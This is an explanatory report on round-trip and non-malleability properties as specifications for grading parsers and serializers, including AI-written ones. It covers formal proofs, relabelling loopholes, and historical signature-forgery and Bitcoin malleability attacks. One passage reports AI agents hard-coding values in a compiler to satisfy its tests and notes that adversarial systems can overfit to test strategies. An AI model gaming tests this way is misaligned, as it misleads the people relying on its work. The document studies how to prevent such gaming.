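# Round-trip and unambiguity properties as specifications for parsers and serializers

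## What are parsers, serializers and format descriptions?

A parser is a function that turns bytes or text into structured data and returns an error on input it rejects. A serializer turns structured data into bytes or text. Nearly every program that opens a file or receives a network message contains such a pair. For almost all of these pairs, parsing the serializer's output should return the original data, which computer scientists call a round-trip property. The format should also be unambiguous, meaning that no message has two readings. Some formats also allow only one encoding for each piece of data.

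These demands can serve as a specification, a statement of what correct code does that anyone can write before seeing the code. For most programs somebody has to work it out from scratch, but much of it is already available for parsers. This has begun to matter more now that AI systems write code faster than people can read it.

### Bytes, values and a small format

A byte is eight bits, or a whole number from 0 to 255. Files and network connections carry only bytes, whereas programs compute with values such as numbers, lists, and records with named fields. A format is a relation that defines which byte strings are valid encodings of which values. It is a relation rather than a function because many formats allow several encodings of the same value.

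For example, a household sensor might report temperature and humidity in messages that start with a kind byte, 1 for temperature and 2 for humidity. Next come a length byte n and n bytes of payload. A value in this format is a kind together with a payload of at most 255 bytes. The sensor's maker decides what the payload means. In this example, temperatures are in tenths of a degree, written as a two-byte number with the most significant byte first.

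To encode a reading of 21.5 degrees by hand, start with the kind byte, 1. The measurement is 215 tenths, so the payload is 0, 215 (that is, 0 × 256 + 215) and its length is 2. The whole message is four bytes long:

```
1      2        0  215
kind   length   payload
```

Programmers would usually write the same bytes in base 16, as 01 02 00 D7. To decode them, a parser reads the first byte, 1, which means the kind is temperature. The second byte is 2, so the payload is the next two bytes, 0 and 215, and the message ends there. The parser also has to reject invalid input. The bytes 3, 2, 0, 215 are not a message, because no kind has the number 3. The bytes 1, 200, 0, 215 are not a message either, because the length byte is 200 and only two bytes follow it.

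A parser that skips this last check will read past the end of the message into whatever lies next in memory. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was a mistake of this type: OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not properly validate the length field of one minor message. Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2019), in *EverParse*, the paper on a tool that generates proved parsers from format descriptions, cite an estimate that it affected up to 55% of the top internet sites. The bug had survived two years of code review, as de Moura (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*

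Length fields cause problems for serializers too. *Narcissus* (Delaware, Suriyakarn and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that derives a serializer and a parser from a format, and introduces it with an example similar to the sensor format. The tool fails when the format contains a list of measurements without its length, because a parser could not find the end of the list. It also fails when an eight-bit length is added, because the length of a list with 256 or more elements does not fit into eight bits and the serializer would truncate it. The derivation succeeds once the format is restricted to lists of fewer than 256 elements. In the sensor format, a payload of 300 bytes would get the length byte 44 (300 − 256), and a parser would return the first 44 bytes and read the other 256 as the start of the next message. The definition of a valid value therefore includes the limit of 255 bytes.

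### Binary formats, text formats and their descriptions

The sensor format is binary. A parser finds each field by its position, and a length before each variable-size field marks where it ends. Other binary formats pack data much more tightly. In UPER, an encoding that 4G and 5G networks use for control messages between phones and base stations, a number from 1 to 8 takes three bits and the next field starts in the middle of a byte, as Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *VUPER*.

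Text formats use readable characters and mark structure with punctuation. In JSON, a text format in wide use on the web, the same reading might look like this:

```
{"kind": "temperature", "payload": [0, 215]}
```

No length appears anywhere. The list ends at its closing bracket and each string at its closing quotation mark, so a quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash in front of it. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines JSON by grammar rules, each of which gives the recipe for one construct in terms of others. The rule for lists, which JSON calls arrays, is

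```
array = begin-array [ value *( value-separator value ) ] end-array
```

that is, an opening bracket, then optionally a value and any number of further values with a comma before each, then a closing bracket. A value may itself be an array, so texts can nest to any depth. The grammar also allows spaces and line breaks around the punctuation, where they carry no meaning, and it allows several spellings of one string: a lone backslash can appear as `"\\"` or as `"\u005C"`. Every JSON value therefore has an endless supply of encodings, while each value of the sensor format has exactly one.

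A grammar like Bray's is one sort of format description, meaning a written definition of a format in a fixed notation. Binary formats have notations of their own. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, uses one in the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the standard for the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The sensor format fits into it in a few lines:

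```
enum { temperature(1), humidity(2) } Kind;

struct {
    Kind kind;
    opaque payload<0..255>;
} Reading;
```

`Kind` takes one byte because its largest number, 2, fits into one. `opaque` stands for raw bytes, and the angle brackets stand for a list preceded by its length in bytes. The length field is just large enough for the maximum, so a maximum of 255 needs one byte. The IETF calls the notation "somewhat casually defined". By default, implementations have to tolerate unknown numbers in an enumeration so that later versions of a protocol can add some. A parser that rejects kind 3 is therefore correct only if a sentence next to the declaration rules out unknown numbers. This report assumes that the sensor format includes such a sentence.

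### Tests and proofs

A formal specification is a mathematical statement about a program. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by the formal verification company Galois, describes it as a summary precise enough to examine instead of the system. For the sensor format, one such statement would be that parsing a serialized reading returns the same kind and payload, for either kind and any payload of at most 255 bytes.

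A test suite can check this on only a tiny fraction of the format's roughly 2.5 × 10^614 valid readings. How much that matters depends on how many inputs a bug affects. If the fraction is ε, then k random tests all miss the bug with probability (1 − ε)^k. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a thousand tests miss a bug affecting one input in ten thousand about 90% of the time.

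Suppose a sensor parser fails on payloads of exactly 255 bytes. A thousand tests with lengths drawn evenly from 0 to 255 will miss this bug only about 2% of the time, and a competent tester would try the longest payload anyway. If the parser instead fails on humidity readings whose payload begins with one particular pair of bytes, a thousand tests will miss the bug more than 99% of the time. Honest programmers seldom write the second kind of bug, but someone planting a backdoor might, and so might a system that has learned to pass tests by any means available. De Moura, who leads development of the proof assistant Lean, cites a C compiler that a team of AI agents wrote in two weeks, which contains hard-coded values to satisfy the test suite. Better tests would probably have caught this, he concedes, but a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy.

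A proof covers all readings at once by reasoning about an arbitrary one, with kind k and a payload p of n bytes, where n is at most 255. The serializer writes the number of k, then n, then p. The parser reads the number of k and recovers k, because the two kinds have different numbers. It then reads n, which is intact because every number up to 255 fits into a byte. Finally, it reads the next n bytes, which are p. The argument uses nothing else about k and p, so it covers every reading. Without the limit of 255, the step about n fails, which is where Narcissus got stuck.

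That argument was about an idealized serializer and parser, but a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or F*, checks such an argument about an exact definition of the code, one logical step at a time. The kernel, which does the checking, can be small; de Moura puts it at a few thousand lines. The proof itself may run to several megabytes, as Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, and anyone who doubts the result can run a second, independent checker on it. It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects a hallucinated proof and the model can try again.

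Lean's kernel can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. The Lean reference manual treats these questions separately, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may be written to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted file. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, rechecks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves that statement. Users must still trust mainly the logic, the tooling, and the person's reading of the statement.

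Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was the effort it took. By Kleppmann's figures, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter of the F* handbook, now reports that AI agents have written verified programs of more than 100,000 lines, including proofs. The main difficulty is now writing the specification.

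### The grading problem

Specifications are hard to find for most software. Galois gives the example of a web browser, which nobody has formally defined and which the company suspects cannot be defined precisely and coherently. Its engineers often find that clients have never considered whether a system should allow some behaviour, or that clients respond to a reported departure from the documentation by saying that it doesn't matter or that the documentation is six months out of date. Anyone who wants such a program verified has to write a specification for that program alone and then convince everyone else that it is the right one.

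Parsers are on Galois' short list of exceptions, along with compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels. A parser usually comes with a published format description, which the author of the code did not write and cannot change. It also comes with an inverse, the serializer. A grader can use the two together to test the code without knowing the right output for each input, because serializing a value and parsing the result should return the original value. This check is not enough alone, because the parser and serializer can share a mistake. For example, if a sensor format uses 1 for temperature and 2 for humidity, an AI system might swap the two codes in both the parser and the serializer. The code would pass the round-trip check but misread every message from a real sensor, and a grader would need the format description to find the error.

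Grading an AI-written parser from the description alone would work roughly as follows. A person or a standards body supplies the description. A program uses one recipe for all formats to turn the description into statements that the parser and serializer must satisfy. The AI system submits its code with proofs of those statements, and the proof assistant accepts or rejects the proofs. Nobody reads the code, which Kleppmann compares to the way nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the remaining human job as checking that the formal statement is the theorem people meant. A shared recipe makes that job smaller, because people check the recipe once and then only the description of each new format.

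A similar approach has worked on a related task. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean, and a tool automatically generated the correctness specification for each translation, without human judgement of individual cases. The models produced verified translations of 97% of the statements by themselves. This is encouraging, but the original statements were already formal, whereas format descriptions are often informal or only partly formal.

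ASN.1 is the notation for the data types that UPER encodes. According to Zhou and colleagues, its standard exists only as descriptive text, with no precise reference implementation. They built a UPER parser with proofs and used it as a test oracle, a reference for the right output, to check seven open-source and four commercial implementations. They found 20 types of inconsistency, even though all the developers had the same published standard to work from. JSON has a clean grammar, but Bray requires only that a parser accept every text that fits it. A parser may also accept other texts, so being lenient does not make a JSON parser incorrect.

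PDF is even harder to specify. PDF viewers repair faulty files because users blame the viewer when a file won't open, and each viewer repairs them differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but it neither matches what real viewers do nor settles what they should do. Galois engineers could not classify most of the files in a large collection as either good or bad, so a grader for PDF parsers would have no correct answers to check against for those files.

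## Which properties can be demanded of any parser and serializer, and what do they leave open?

A grader can specify most of what a parser and serializer must do without knowing anything about the format. A parser p maps each byte string either to a member of V, the set of valid values, or to ⊥, the error result. A serializer s maps each member of V to a byte string. In the sensor format, p(1, 2, 0, 215) is the temperature reading with payload 0, 215. We assume for now that p always receives a whole message and must account for every byte of it.

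### Five definitions

In the 2019 EverParse paper, Ramananandro and colleagues name five properties of such functions:

| Name | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| correct with respect to s | p(s(v)) = v for every v in V | parsing the serialization of a valid value returns that value |
| exact with respect to s | p(b) ≠ ⊥ exactly when b = s(v) for some v in V | the parser accepts the serializer's outputs and nothing else |
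| non-malleable | if p(x) = p(y) ≠ ⊥, then x = y | each value has at most one accepted encoding |
| complete | for every v in V there is a b with p(b) = v | each value has at least one accepted encoding |
| secure | non-malleable and complete | each value has exactly one accepted encoding |

"Correct" means that the value round trip holds. Correctness and exactness relate a parser to a particular serializer, while the other three properties concern the parser alone. "Secure" here covers only the matching between values and byte strings. EverParse proves memory safety separately.

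The table does not include the byte round trip, which requires that s(v) = b whenever p(b) = v. A pair has both round trips exactly when the parser is correct and exact. Suppose p is correct and exact, and p(b) = v. By exactness, b = s(w) for some value w. By correctness, p(b) = w, so w = v and b = s(v). In the other direction, the value round trip is correctness, which implies that the parser accepts every output of the serializer, and the byte round trip implies that it accepts nothing else.

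Exactness alone does not guarantee that round trips succeed. Suppose a sensor format uses kind 1 for temperature and kind 2 for humidity. The serializer follows the format, but the parser swaps the two kinds. The parser is exact, because it accepts precisely the strings that the serializer produces. It is also secure, because every reading has exactly one accepted encoding. But it reads every serialized temperature as a humidity, so both round trips fail.

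### Consequences of the round trips

The value round trip, p(s(v)) = v, makes the serializer injective, so two different values never get the same bytes. If s(v) = s(w), applying p to both sides gives v = w. The parser must also be complete, since it accepts s(v), an encoding of v.

The byte round trip makes the parser non-malleable, because if p(x) = p(y) = v, then x = s(v) = y.

A non-malleable and complete parser p has exactly one correct serializer. For each value v, completeness guarantees at least one string b with p(b) = v, and non-malleability allows at most one. A correct serializer must turn v into a string that p parses as v, so it must return b. Parsing b and serializing the result therefore gives back b, so the byte round trip also holds.

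If the parser is complete but malleable, the round-trip property allows more than one correct serializer. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) gives the example of run-length encoding, which replaces each run of equal characters with the character and a count. The encoding of "aaaa" should be the single pair ('a', 4), but the list ('a', 3), ('a', 1) also decodes to "aaaa", so an encoder that returned it would pass the round trip. Eight lists with positive counts decode to "aaaa", one for each way of cutting four letters into consecutive pieces. The specification therefore also requires that all counts are positive and that neighbouring pairs have different characters, which leaves only one valid output for each input.

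A counterpart to the last lemma is that if a serializer is injective, exactly one parser is correct and exact with respect to it. For that parser, p(b) is the value v for which s(v) = b, or ⊥ if there is no such value. *Ethereum's Recursive Length Prefix in ACL2* (2020) defines its decoder this way. Recursive Length Prefix is the format in which the Ethereum blockchain encodes nested data, and ACL2 is a theorem prover. The paper first proves the encoder injective. The byte round trip then follows directly from the decoder's definition, and the value round trip follows from the byte round trip and injectivity. This definition is more abstract than the existing Python reference code for the decoder and, in the paper's words, "manifestly correct". Such a definition gives no method for finding v, so a practical decoder also needs an algorithm and a proof that the algorithm agrees with the definition.

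What remains to be proved depends on whether a parser, a serializer or a relation defines the format. In EverParse, parser specifications define the format, as Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues explain in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025). A function returns only one result for each input, so a format defined this way is automatically unambiguous, but EverParse must still prove that no value has two encodings. The Ethereum paper starts from the serializer, which automatically gives each value one encoding, so it must prove that no two values share an encoding. Narcissus starts from a relation, which may link one value to many byte strings and one byte string to many values. Neither property is automatic in Narcissus, but it can describe formats that the other two approaches cannot.

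### Parsers that read only part of their input

Parsers often receive more bytes than they need. Given 1, 2, 0, 215, 2, 1, 64, a sensor parser should return the temperature reading and report that it used four bytes, so the next call can start at the humidity reading. By the definitions above, this parser would be malleable, because it returns the same reading with or without the last three bytes.

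EverParse and Vest, a tool that generates verified parsers and serializers in the programming language Rust, solve this by letting the parser return a pair (n, v), where n is the number of bytes consumed. The properties then concern only those n bytes. Writing |b| for the length of b and b[..n] for its first n bytes, Vest's *properties.rs*, the source file with the formal statements, amounts to this:

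```
value round trip:    if v is valid, then p(s(v)) = (|s(v)|, v)
byte round trip:     if p(b) = (n, v), then v is valid and s(v) = b[..n]
non-malleability:    if p(x) = (m, v) and p(y) = (n, v), then x[..m] = y[..n]
```

The value round trip now also requires the parser to consume the entire serialization. If a parser returned the right value but reported consuming one byte too few, the next parser would start one byte too early.

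The lemmas carry over with the same proofs. Vest's machine-checked proof of non-malleability is two lines long and applies the byte round trip once to each input. EverParse's version of non-malleability also requires m = n. This holds in Vest too, because another lemma shows that the byte count a parser returns never exceeds the length of its input. The two equal prefixes therefore have lengths m and n, so m = n.

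Vest's formal statement of non-malleability covers changes to the consumed bytes only. The paraphrase in its overview is stronger: any in-place modification or truncation of an accepted input will change the parser's behaviour. The caller must decide what to do with any bytes after the consumed ones. To parse whole messages, the caller can accept b only if n = |b|, and the resulting parser inherits both round trips. The parser in *CBCL* (2026), verified in Lean for a language that agents use to communicate, rejects trailing input in this way at the top level. Zhou and colleagues leave trailing bits out of VUPER's properties because they don't affect the decoded value, but a program that also hashes or signs the raw bytes will treat inputs with different trailing bits as different messages.

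Since UPER fields can start in the middle of a byte, VUPER's parser and serializer also differ in taking both a buffer and a position in it. This breaks the proof of non-malleability. For example, a sensor pair could use the codes 1 and 2 for messages starting at even byte positions and swap them at odd positions. Both round trips would hold at every position, yet each reading would have two encodings. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove separately that what the serializer writes does not depend on the buffer's contents or the position, and they define a matching property for the parser. They also prove that the serializer does not change bits outside its own stretch of the buffer, so writing a message's second field cannot damage the first.

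### Different names for the same properties

The three tools use overlapping vocabularies:

| Property | EverParse | Vest | VUPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| value round trip | correct | round trip (serialize, then parse) | surjection |
| byte round trip | correct and exact together imply it | round trip (parse, then serialize) | injection |
| at most one accepted encoding per value | non-malleable or injective | parser non-malleability | non-malleability |
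| at least one accepted encoding per value | complete or surjective | parser completeness | no separate name |
| no two values with the same serialization | correctness implies it | serializer non-ambiguity | non-ambiguity |

VUPER's terms are the most likely to mislead, because VUPER uses "surjection" and "injection" for the two round-trip properties, which depend on the serializer as well as the parser. In ordinary mathematics, a parser is surjective if it can return every valid value and injective if it never returns the same value for two accepted strings. The sensor parser that swaps the two kinds is surjective and injective in this ordinary sense, but it fails both of VUPER's properties because its serializer does not swap them.

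"Ambiguity" is harder to define, because people apply the word to serializers, formats and grammars. An injective serializer does not guarantee an unambiguous format. Suppose the sensor's maker allowed senders to leave out the length byte. The string 1, 2, 0, 215 could then be a temperature reading with a length byte and the payload 0, 215, or one without a length byte and with the payload 2, 0, 215. This format is ambiguous, but a serializer that always writes the length and a parser that always treats the second byte as the length would still satisfy both round trips, because both use only the part of the format that includes the length byte. The parser would misread messages from any sensor that left it out. A proof about one parser and one serializer is therefore not a proof about the format, unless the format is defined as whatever that pair does.

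A format can also be unambiguous even if its grammar is ambiguous. In Bray's JSON grammar, opening and closing brackets may each have spaces on either side. The text `[ ]` therefore has two derivations, because the space can belong to either bracket. Both derivations describe the empty array, so no reader can get a wrong value from the text. A round trip depends on how many values a text can have, so a check that counts derivations can report a problem where there is none.

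Conversely, an unambiguous grammar yields an unambiguous format only if a rule also assigns one value to each derivation. Each message in the sensor format has only one derivation. But suppose the maker wanted parsers to return temperatures and forgot to specify the order of the two payload bytes. One parser would read 0, 215 as 21.5 degrees, and another would read it as 5,504 degrees (215 × 256 tenths).

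### The properties are independent

Neither round trip implies the other, and two small changes to the sensor format show this.

The first change inserts a padding byte after the kind. The serializer sets this byte to 0, and the parser ignores it. The 21.5-degree reading becomes 1, 0, 2, 0, 215, and parsing those bytes returns the reading, so the value round trip holds. But the string 1, 7, 2, 0, 215 parses to the same reading, and serializing that reading produces a 0 where the 7 was. The byte round trip therefore fails, and each value has 256 accepted encodings.

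Whether this is a bug depends on the format. If the format requires the padding to be 0, the parser is too lenient. Delaware and colleagues discuss a byte reserved for future use, which conforming senders may fill with anything. A correct parser then has to accept all 256 possibilities, and Narcissus deliberately derives one that does. Its serializer is one of many that the format permits, and its parser inverts all of them. Such formats need a weaker requirement than the byte round trip, unless the padding byte is counted as part of the value. Counting it restores the byte round trip, but two readings that differ only in their padding then become different values, and every program that compares readings has to ignore the padding.

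The second change starts from the original format and drops the 255-byte limit from the definition of a valid value. The serializer then truncates the length of a 300-byte payload to 44, as before, and the value round trip fails. The byte round trip still holds, because the parser only returns payloads of at most 255 bytes, which the serializer handles correctly. A test that parses byte strings and serializes the results would never find this bug, so testers need to start from values as well.

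The serializer in this example is still injective on whole messages, because its output contains the full payload. A parser given the end of the message could ignore the length byte and recover all 300 bytes. So injectivity of the serializer is weaker than the value round trip with a given parser.

The following table collects these pairs, together with some from the next subsection, and treats every input as a whole message.

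| Parser and serializer | Value round trip | Byte round trip | Exact | Non-malleable | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as intended | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| parser ignores a padding byte | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| serializer truncates long lengths | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| only the parser swaps the kinds | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| parser rejects everything | no | yes | no | yes | no |
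| both swap the kinds | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| both flip every bit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Relabelling

The last two rows are a problem for anyone who wants to grade with these properties alone. Suppose a pair (p, s) has both round trips. We can make a new serializer that runs s and then flips every bit, and a new parser that flips every bit and then runs p. The new pair also has both round trips, because the two flips cancel. But the 21.5-degree reading, 1, 2, 0, 215, becomes 254, 253, 255, 40, which no sensor on the market could decode.

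The same works for any reversible change to the byte strings, to the values or to both. Let f be a one-to-one mapping of the set of byte strings onto itself and g a one-to-one mapping of V onto itself, and define

```
s'(v) = f(s(g(v)))
p'(b) = g⁻¹(p(f⁻¹(b))), or ⊥ if p(f⁻¹(b)) = ⊥
```

The new pair satisfies the value round trip because p'(s'(v)) = g⁻¹(p(s(g(v)))) = g⁻¹(g(v)) = v. For the byte round trip, suppose p'(b) = v. Then p(f⁻¹(b)) = g(v). By the byte round trip of the old pair, s(g(v)) = f⁻¹(b), so s'(v) = f(f⁻¹(b)) = b. For example, f could flip bits and g could swap temperature and humidity.

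A swap can be much harder to notice than that. If g exchanges only the temperature readings 21.5 and 21.6, the pair works with real sensors except at these two temperatures, and testing the parser against its own serializer cannot reveal the swap.

The new format also doesn't have to resemble the old one. The sensor format has fewer than 256^256 valid readings, so somebody could number them and write each reading's number in 256 bytes, with no kind byte or length byte. This format would have every property in the table. If two parser-serializer pairs have both round trips for the same set V, parsing with one and serializing with the other translates one-to-one between the strings they accept. The round trips require a one-to-one matching between values and byte strings, but they don't determine which byte strings or which matching.

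A grammar that only separates valid strings from invalid ones removes only part of this freedom. Suppose the grader checks that the parser accepts exactly the byte strings that are valid sensor messages. With N valid readings, N! matchings between readings and strings are still possible, including the one with the kinds swapped. The description must also supply meanings, as the declaration of the sensor format does by attaching the names `temperature` and `humidity` to the numbers 1 and 2.

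### Guarantees about nothing

A parser that rejects every input is non-malleable, since it never accepts two encodings of the same value. It also satisfies the byte round trip, which applies only to successful parses. Completeness and the value round trip rule it out if V is non-empty.

That proviso matters because real libraries contain such parsers. Vest has a building block called `Fail` that "always fails with a custom error message", according to its library documentation. Secure Foundations' reference page *Trait SecureSpecCombinator* lists `Fail` among the components for which both round trips are proved. The value round trip covers only valid values, so a parser that never succeeds can satisfy it if no value counts as valid. `Fail` is useful inside larger parsers, for example to reject a case that a protocol forbids, but an entire submission that rejects every input could pass in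 the same way.

The set V is therefore part of the specification, and whoever submits the code should not choose it. In Vest, each component defines its own valid values and preconditions, and all the theorems assume that the preconditions hold. A precondition that is never true would make all the theorems trivially true. An author could also exclude only the values that are hard to handle, which would be less obvious.

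Sometimes there is a good reason to leave values out of a round-trip theorem. *CBCL* proves a general theorem for symbols, which are names written as plain text, but only for "safe" ones. A safe symbol is not empty, contains no delimiters and doesn't look like an integer or a truth value. The restriction is necessary because the serializer would write a symbol named `42` as 42, and the parser would return a number. This doesn't affect programs that never create unsafe symbols, but a program that takes symbol names from users has to check that they are safe before serializing them. For other kinds of data, *CBCL* checks ten concrete examples, including strings, negative integers and nested lists.

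Round-trip properties can also be too weak when the serializer is allowed to fail. Zhou and colleagues state VUPER's value round trip only for cases where encoding succeeds, since a buffer can be too small. A serializer that always reports failure satisfies this property, and if the parser also always fails, the pair satisfies the byte round trip too. Vest avoids the problem in its specification, where the serializer is a mathematical function that always returns a result. Its executable serializer may still run out of space, and the contract restricts only what happens when it succeeds. The executable parser, by contrast, must fail exactly when the specification fails. A grader who copies these statements should add that serialization must succeed for every valid value whenever the buffer is large enough.

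### Tying the code to the intended format

To exclude relabelled formats, the grader needs some statement that mentions the actual bytes. The most complete one is the format itself, written as a relation F that contains (v, b) whenever b is a valid encoding of v. Correct code then has to satisfy two conditions:

```
serializer:  (v, s(v)) is in F for every valid v
parser:      p(b) = v exactly when (v, b) is in F
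```

The value round trip follows from these conditions, because (v, s(v)) is in F and the parser's condition then gives p(s(v)) = v. If F allows only one encoding per value, the byte round trip follows too, because when p(b) = v, both (v, b) and (v, s(v)) are in F, so b = s(v). The conditions also rule out an ambiguous F. If F linked one byte string to two values, p would have to return both, so no parser could satisfy the conditions.

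Zhou and colleagues considered this approach for VUPER but rejected it. They argue that, for a format with one encoding per value, a relation gives mathematically equivalent guarantees and requires additional proofs. This is true if the relation only records what the serializer does, but not if somebody writes it from the standard, independently of the serializer, because the bit-flipped pair satisfies the round trips and violates the relation. They chose not to verify VUPER's compiler for a similar reason. They hold that the encoders and decoders it produces define the meaning of an ASN.1 description, so verifying it would be circular.

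That position is hard to reconcile with their use of VUPER as a test oracle. When VUPER and a commercial parser give different results for a message, the round-trip proofs cannot settle which one deviates from the standard, since both could have perfect round trips. Somebody has to look up the relevant passage. The proofs only ensure that VUPER's parser and serializer are consistent with each other, so its authority as an oracle depends on how carefully the standard was transcribed.

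A relation can also be wrong. If it wrongly assigns 1 to humidity, all code that satisfies it will misread real sensors. The relation still helps because it puts the meaning of the bytes in one short definition, which people can compare with the standard or a program can derive from the format description.

An easier remedy is to use test vectors, which are values paired with their known encodings. A single vector, the 21.5-degree reading with 1, 2, 0, 215, exposes both the flipped bits and the swapped kinds. But k vectors still leave (N − k)! possible matchings, even if the grader knows which strings are valid, so they can't detect a swap between two readings they don't include. Vectors are much more effective if the grader knows other things about the code. For instance, if the grader is certain that the code writes the length as an ordinary number and copies the payload unchanged, one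 vector for each kind is enough to determine the rest.

A reference implementation can supply the expected answer for every input, but the grader then has to compare values from two programs that may store them differently. Zhou and colleagues convert every parser's output to a standard JSON representation before comparing. A mistake in that conversion can hide a real disagreement or produce a spurious one. The reference may also have bugs, and code that matches it will reproduce them.

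Trusting one half of a pair can be enough. In the run-length example, *Eliciting Specifications* includes the decoder in the specification, which people have to trust, and leaves only the encoder to be written. An encoder that flipped bits would fail because the decoder would not flip them back. More generally, if the trusted parser is non-malleable and complete, the value round trip fully determines the serializer. Checking a parser against a trusted serializer requires both round trips. The value round trip alone doesn't constrain the parser on byte strings that the serializer never produces, and an attacker can send those.

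## What attacks follow when one message has several encodings, or one encoding several readings?

A digital signature protects a byte string, but the program that receives the string acts on the value it parses from those bytes. The signer computes the signature from the bytes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly those bytes. This check doesn't cover what the bytes mean. If a parser accepts several encodings of a value, an attacker can look for one that is easy to forge, or re-encode someone else's message. If one byte string has two readings, the attacker can get it signed under one and use it under the other.

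### Forging a signature with ignored bytes

PKCS #1 v1.5 is a standard for signatures with the RSA cryptosystem. The public key is a pair of numbers (N, e), where N is the product of two large secret primes. The private key is a number d, which is hard to compute without the primes. The signer turns a number m into a signature σ, and the verifier recovers m:

```
sign:    σ = m^d mod N
verify:  m = σ^e mod N
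```

This is unsafe if every m is acceptable, because anyone can pick σ first and compute the m that it signs. The standard therefore accepts only numbers of a very special form. The signer hashes the document to a short digest and writes the digest, with the name of the hash function, in DER, a set of ASN.1 encoding rules meant to allow one encoding per value. Padding in front fills the block to the size of N. With a 2,048-bit N and the hash function SHA-256, the block has 256 bytes:

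```
00 01 | FF (202 times) | 00 | hash name and digest (51 bytes)
```

Exactly one block is right for a given document, and finding its signature requires d.

The verifier computes σ^e mod N, skips the padding, parses the rest and compares the digest with the document's. Some parsers ignored any bytes after the ASN.1 structure. Bleichenbacher, a cryptographer, realised that an attacker could then shorten the padding and move the structure forward:

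```
00 01 00 | hash name and digest (51 bytes) | any 202 bytes
```

Instead of one acceptable block there are now 256^202. If e is 3, as in many older keys, the attacker needs only a number whose cube is one of them:

1. Write the block for the forged document with zeros in the last 202 bytes. Read as a number, it is about 2^2032.
2. Take the cube root, about 2^677, and round it up to a whole number σ.
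3. Rounding up raises the cube by at most about 3 × (2^677)², or roughly 2^1356. The ignored bytes have room for numbers up to 2^1616, so the first 54 bytes stay intact.
4. The cube is smaller than N, so reducing it mod N changes nothing, and the verifier recovers the forged block.

The attacker never touches the private key. The trick fails with the common exponent 65,537, because even 2^65537 is far larger than N.

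Ramananandro and colleagues report that this attack has reappeared in dozens of implementations, some of which stayed vulnerable for years. One parser accepted arbitrary parameters next to the name of the hash function, and another let a length overflow so that only its last four bytes counted. All the bugs let an attacker impersonate any server or sign malicious software updates. Such bugs are hard to find by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs, because a random change to a signed message usually just invalidates the signature.

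These parsers accept all correctly generated signatures, so a value round-trip test would miss the bugs. Non-malleability rules them out, but only if it covers the whole input. Vest's version covers only the bytes the parser consumes, so the original forgery would still work if the calling code ignored any remaining bytes.

Ramananandro and colleagues described the ASN.1 part of the block in EverParse's notation and put the generated parser into mbedTLS, a cryptographic library. The parser rejected every forgery variant they had listed. They still recommend not parsing the block at all. The verifier can serialize the digest it expects and compare the bytes, so an attacker has no lenient parser to exploit.

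### Re-encoding a Bitcoin payment

The signature on a Bitcoin transaction cannot cover itself, but the transaction's identifier is a hash of the whole serialized transaction, including the signature. Anyone who re-encodes the signature therefore changes the identifier without invalidating the payment.

Decker and Wattenhofer (2014), in *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox*, explain how. A short script in the transaction supplies the signature and the public key, each after an instruction that gives its length. Bitcoin had several instructions for the same length, so these two scripts (in base 16) do the same thing:

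```
48 <signature> 41 <public key>
4D 48 00 <signature> 4D 41 00 <public key>
```

In the second script, 4D introduces a two-byte length.

An attacker could use this against an exchange that tracks its payments by identifier alone. The attacker withdraws coins, intercepts the exchange's transaction as it spreads through the network, re-encodes it and broadcasts the new version. Both versions spend the same coins, so the network confirms only one. If it confirms the attacker's version, the attacker has the coins, but the exchange finds no confirmed transaction with its own identifier and credits the attacker's account or pays again. Bitcoin Core, the reference client, was not vulnerable, because it updates its record of unspent coins from every confirmed transaction.

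Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, blamed this attack when it collapsed in February 2014 with a loss of more than 850,000 bitcoins. Decker and Wattenhofer had been recording transactions since January 2013, through connections to about a fifth of the network's reachable nodes. They found 35,202 sets of transactions, worth 302,700 bitcoins in total, that were identical apart from the signature scripts. In 28,595 of these sets, somebody had used the re-encoding above and the network had confirmed one of the versions. The network confirmed the modified version in 5,670 of those cases.

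The timing of the attacks hardly fits Mt. Gox's account. Those before it halted withdrawals involved only 1,811 bitcoins, of which attackers could have stolen barely 386 at the overall success rate. More than 25,000 attacks came on 10 and 11 February, just after Mt. Gox had publicly blamed malleability, so most were probably imitations. The recordings can't rule out thefts before 2013. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues go further and cite evidence that Mt. Gox used malleability "only as an excuse". The 2019 EverParse paper gives a figure of 300,000 bitcoins for transactions confirmed under a changed identifier, but this includes failed attempts, and the successful ones moved 64,564.

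A proof of non-malleability might not have helped. The EverParse description of Bitcoin treats the script as an uninterpreted byte string. The generated parser is provably non-malleable, yet it accepts both scripts above because they are different byte strings and therefore different values. The proof would stop the attack only if the two scripts were the same value in V, because the parser would then have to reject one of them.

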